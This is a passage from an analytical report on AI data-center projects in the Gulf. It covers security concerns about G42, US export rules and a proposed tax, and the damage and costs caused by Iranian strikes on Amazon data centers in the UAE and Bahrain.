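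In the UAE, Dent worries most about G42. The company had close links with Chinese technology companies until 2023, when it publicly renounced them under pressure from the Biden administration. Dent doesn't think that promise is enough, and wants outsiders to be able to check G42's operations, ownership and partnerships. She is also concerned that Saudi Arabia still works with both American and Chinese technology companies, which makes it harder to show that its data centers are secure.

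Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, said the July upgrade recognized the strength of the country's export controls, Ata reported. The upgrade is good evidence of the UAE's standing in Washington but weaker evidence of its security, because the Commerce Department also gave military and economic reasons for it.

G42's better reply is the Common Operating Picture, the voluntary monitoring system it is testing. If the system works, it would meet much of Dent's demand for independent verification. But a system that tracks chip use might not detect a compromised contractor or a customer's hidden owner.

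Stargate UAE has some protection because OpenAI and Oracle will run it. They have their own secrets to guard, including OpenAI's models, and American law applies to them directly. A data center that G42 or Humain runs alone for foreign customers would lack that protection. Dent's concerns therefore apply most to the kind of project that the opportunity argument favors. If a tax drove American operators out, Gulf companies would face less competition but find it harder to persuade Washington to send them chips.

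### Would China "take all of them"?

Trump justified the penalty for building data centers abroad by saying that if they went to other countries, China "will take all of them". Taken literally, the claim is wrong for the Gulf. The largest campus planned there is for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, its only named main user is OpenAI, and China has no right to the buildings or the chips.

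Trump may have meant that Chinese companies would use the data centers. That was a reasonable worry before 19 November, because Chinese companies could then legally rent as much compute as an operator would sell them. The new rule limits them to about 1 MW of older chips at a site, or at a group of linked sites, unless BIS grants a license. An operator could break the rule, and Chinese customers could hide their identity by renting through other companies, but they would struggle to conceal their use of most of a gigawatt campus.

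He may instead have been worried about smuggling. Huang's testimony gives that fear some support, and BIS considered the risk serious enough to add five countries to its list. But smuggling works best with small shipments that nobody checks on later. Removing the machines from a building in Abu Dhabi while OpenAI was using them would be much harder.

The penalty also targets the wrong companies for this purpose. BIS exempted companies headquartered in the US from the new licenses, even in the five countries where it thinks diversion is most likely, evidently because it trusts them more than other buyers. The day after the exemption took effect, Trump threatened to tax the same companies for building abroad.

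A tax could even help Chinese companies grow in the Gulf. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei wouldn't owe it, and both already have customers there. If Amazon or Microsoft raised its prices in Riyadh to cover the tax, some customers would move to Humain and others to Alibaba. Humain would need an American license to add chips for its new customers, while Alibaba could expand with Chinese chips.

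## How does the war with Iran affect the Gulf's case?

The war has not stopped work on the Gulf's largest AI projects, but Iranian attacks have permanently destroyed customer data at Amazon's sites and given foreign tenants a reason to wait. The opportunity argument's fourth premise is that investors and tenants would accept the region's security risk. Gulf governments and their funds accept it, but foreign tenants seem less sure. Gulf ownership of a data center may not reassure them, because Iran has threatened G42 and struck a Bahraini company's data center that hosted Amazon's cloud.

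### The attacks on data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The resulting outages in banking, ride-hailing and payment services lasted more than 24 hours, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported.

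AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centers separate enough that one can fail while the others keep running. The March strikes badly impaired two of the UAE region's three zones at once, according to an AWS statement reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the service in Bahrain again later that month. In April, disruption at a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

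A ceasefire and a June memorandum of understanding reduced the fighting for a while. In July Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and Iran attacked Bahrain again, this time with missiles. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls Iran's missile forces, said on 21 July that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there. CNBC couldn't verify that claim at the time. ACLED, a group that monitors conflicts, later confirmed strikes on 18 and 21 July on a site of the Bahraini telecom company Batelco that hosted Amazon Web Services, and on 22 and 24 July on Amazon's own data center in Zallaq. The Chinese financial site CFi reported that European satellite images also showed damage at two Amazon locations.

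On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had already moved. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

MongoDB, a database company, said in its incident report *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' systems in Bahrain were not running and that it could neither move them nor restore them from backups. On 3 September it marked the incident as resolved to tidy its status page, but said the problem was continuing.

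The war isn't over. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that peace talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. In Yemen, the Iran-backed Houthis have repeatedly attacked Saudi military, oil and transport sites. They could also threaten Oxagon, DataVolt's Red Sea site in NEOM. Oxagon is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, but the Houthis have fired missiles at Eilat, an Israeli port not far from NEOM.

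### How the danger adds to costs

#### Insurance

Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, described the cost of insuring data centers as "ballooning". Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers weren't comfortable with certain risks and that some clients were thinking twice about going ahead.

The report gave no premiums, but even a fairly low one would change the economics. On a 1 GW site worth $40 billion, extra insurance at 1% of the value would cost $400 million a year, slightly more than the site would save by using cheap Saudi electricity. Over ten years, the extra insurance would cost as much as a one-time 10% tax.

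An owner that can't get insurance bears the risk itself. If it has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing the whole site, its expected annual loss is the same $400 million.

#### Protection

People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE is considering ways to protect its 5 GW campus, including missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems, according to The Straits Times. Some buildings could go underground. Officials were also considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the UAE's north and northeast.

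Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA described data centers as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and thought there wasn't much anyone could do to protect them from bombs and drones. His point applies most to existing buildings, but even an underground data center has to release its heat outdoors, so some of its cooling equipment would remain exposed.

Spreading the campus across the country would limit the damage from any one attack. This suits running AI models, because a user's question can go to any site that is still working. Training a large model is harder to split, since thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Each new location would also need its own power connection and defenses.

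#### Backup capacity

The AWS outages showed that having several data centers in one small country is not enough of a backup in a war. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its design could withstand. In an incident report, *Prisma Access* (2026), the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks advised customers in March to move from Bahrain to Europe or India. A bank that must by law keep its data in its home country may not be able to move it, and such banks are among the customers that Gulf companies most hope to win.

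An AI company that trains models can save copies of a half-trained model abroad and resume training there, so it needn't lose much data. But it would need spare chips there, and the chips it lost in the Gulf would cost far more than an ordinary cloud company's servers.

#### Shipping and cables

Chips can travel by air, but transformers, generators and cooling units mostly come by sea. The main ports of Abu Dhabi and Dubai lie inside the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran continues to claim attacks on ships. The UAE also has ports outside the strait, but these aren't entirely safe. On 6 December a projectile hit a tanker anchored off one of them, Khor Fakkan, one of six incidents involving tankers in the region in three days.

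Undersea cables are another weak point. An Abu Dhabi data center that serves Europe or India depends on cables that run through contested waters, and repair ships can't work safely under fire. But Amazon has attributed its outages to the strikes, not to damaged cables.

#### What could this cost a 1 GW site?

The table gives rough costs of these risks for the same $40 billion site, including $15 billion for the building. The percentages and the delay are assumptions, and the lost profit again assumes that the company earns 50% more each year than the site costs it.

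| If | Cost |
|---|---|
| extra insurance costs 1% of the site's value | $400 million a year |
| protection adds 20% to the cost of the building | $3 billion once |
| the site opens six months late | $1.4 billion in lost profit |
| the owner builds 100 MW of backup abroad | $4 billion once |

Large AI companies could avoid some of that last cost by using data centers they already have. Humain has no comparable network of data centers, so the war is a bigger handicap for a new Gulf company like it than for Microsoft or Google.

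### Has the war stopped construction?

Work in Abu Dhabi continued through the war, Humain says it is on schedule, and Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed", as Combs reported. Khazna told Bloomberg in September that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

All of these companies have projects to sell, so their actions are better evidence than their reassurances. Amazon, which had lost more than any other American company, announced up to 50 MW of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia about five weeks after the July missile strikes. Investors kept committing money too. A Saudi government fund signed two loans for Humain's data centers in November, and a large private-equity group told Bloomberg it was looking for Gulf data centers to buy and later resell at a profit.

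None of the main American partners has announced that it is pulling out of a Gulf project because of the war, but OpenAI's position in Abu Dhabi is weaker than the original announcement suggested. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease by mid-September, and the Journal wrote that the deal appeared to have stalled (*The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, Hindustan Times, 2026). OpenAI didn't comment to the newspaper, and elsewhere it has cited "good progress" without saying whether it has signed.

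The war may not be the reason, since OpenAI has also cut back Stargate in other countries. Either way, G42 could soon open 200 MW of very expensive capacity without a signed lease from its main tenant.

A managing director at FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data-center operators in the region, told Bloomberg that the war had not deterred local investors. He said foreign investors were split between those going ahead at almost the same pace and those waiting to see what happens. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that lawyers are also arguing harder over force majeure clauses, which excuse a company from its obligations after events such as war. A lease is worth less to a bank as collateral if the tenant can stop paying rent after a missile strike.

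Construction already under way is also poor evidence about future projects. G42 has probably paid for much of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, so finishing it makes sense even if the company would now hesitate to start it. The remaining 4 GW of the campus will be better evidence. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers.

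### Does American involvement attract attacks?

According to Kartashov (2026), in *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*, a report in a Russian state newspaper, the IRGC gave two reasons for its 21 July attack on Amazon's data center in Bahrain. It said that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence, and that the attack was retaliation for American attacks on construction sites and civilian areas.

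In April, Iran threatened to retaliate against Stargate UAE if the US bombed Iranian power plants. A military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, made the threat in a video that showed the Abu Dhabi site. Tom's Guide quoted him threatening technology companies "in the region with American shareholders". The IRGC had also named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

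Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) makes the fullest case that the data centers were attacked because of their American ties. Muhammad Saad argues that the Gulf states sided with the US over China on AI, and that Washington then used the same cloud systems in its military operations. He points to reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favors a smaller American military role abroad.

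Saad's account of Iran's motives is well supported, but his account of the data centers is less so. AWS has data centers around the world, so the military's use of Claude doesn't show that any of that work took place in Bahrain or the UAE. This may make no difference, though. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that data centers don't carry labels showing an enemy which ones hold military data, and that to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

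American ties probably affect which data centers Iran targets, but they can't be the whole explanation for its attacks, since it has also hit refineries and tourist attractions in the Gulf.

### Does it bring protection?

Hosting American companies might also make a site safer, because the US government has more reason to defend a place that holds OpenAI's models and billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In July the head of a defense-technology company advised commercial firms to coordinate with the military for protection, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026).

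The US military presence in the Gulf has not prevented Iranian attacks so far. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, but Iran hit Amazon's facilities there in both spring and summer. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops. That could put it close to good air defenses, but Iran has targeted the base during the war. By late June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026).

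Even so, the Gulf would be more exposed without American interceptors and warning systems. The Gulf states get these through their alliances with the US government, and the systems protect a Humain data center in Riyadh about as well as an Amazon one next door. The Gulf states would therefore not necessarily lose them if Amazon left.

### What if American companies withdrew?

If American companies sold their buildings to Gulf owners and stayed on as tenants, the danger of Iranian strikes would hardly change. The Batelco site belonged to a Bahraini company, but the date of one strike on it matches the IRGC's announcement that it had hit Amazon. Iran apparently cared more about whose cloud the building hosted than about who owned it.

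If American companies withdrew completely, some sites might become less attractive targets. G42 would benefit less, because it is on Iran's list in its own right and has Microsoft as a shareholder. American bases would also remain in the region, and Iran began firing at its Gulf neighbors because they hosted American forces. If the presence of American companies brings some extra protection, G42 and Humain would lose it and have to ask their own governments for more.

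Gulf companies would therefore be safest if their American tenants left, but they would also lose the most business. Chinese cloud companies could benefit more. The IRGC's list included only two non-American companies, G42 and another Emirati company, so Iran apparently left off Alibaba and Huawei. A customer in Dubai that worries about missiles could reasonably consider a Chinese-run data center safer than one run by G42.
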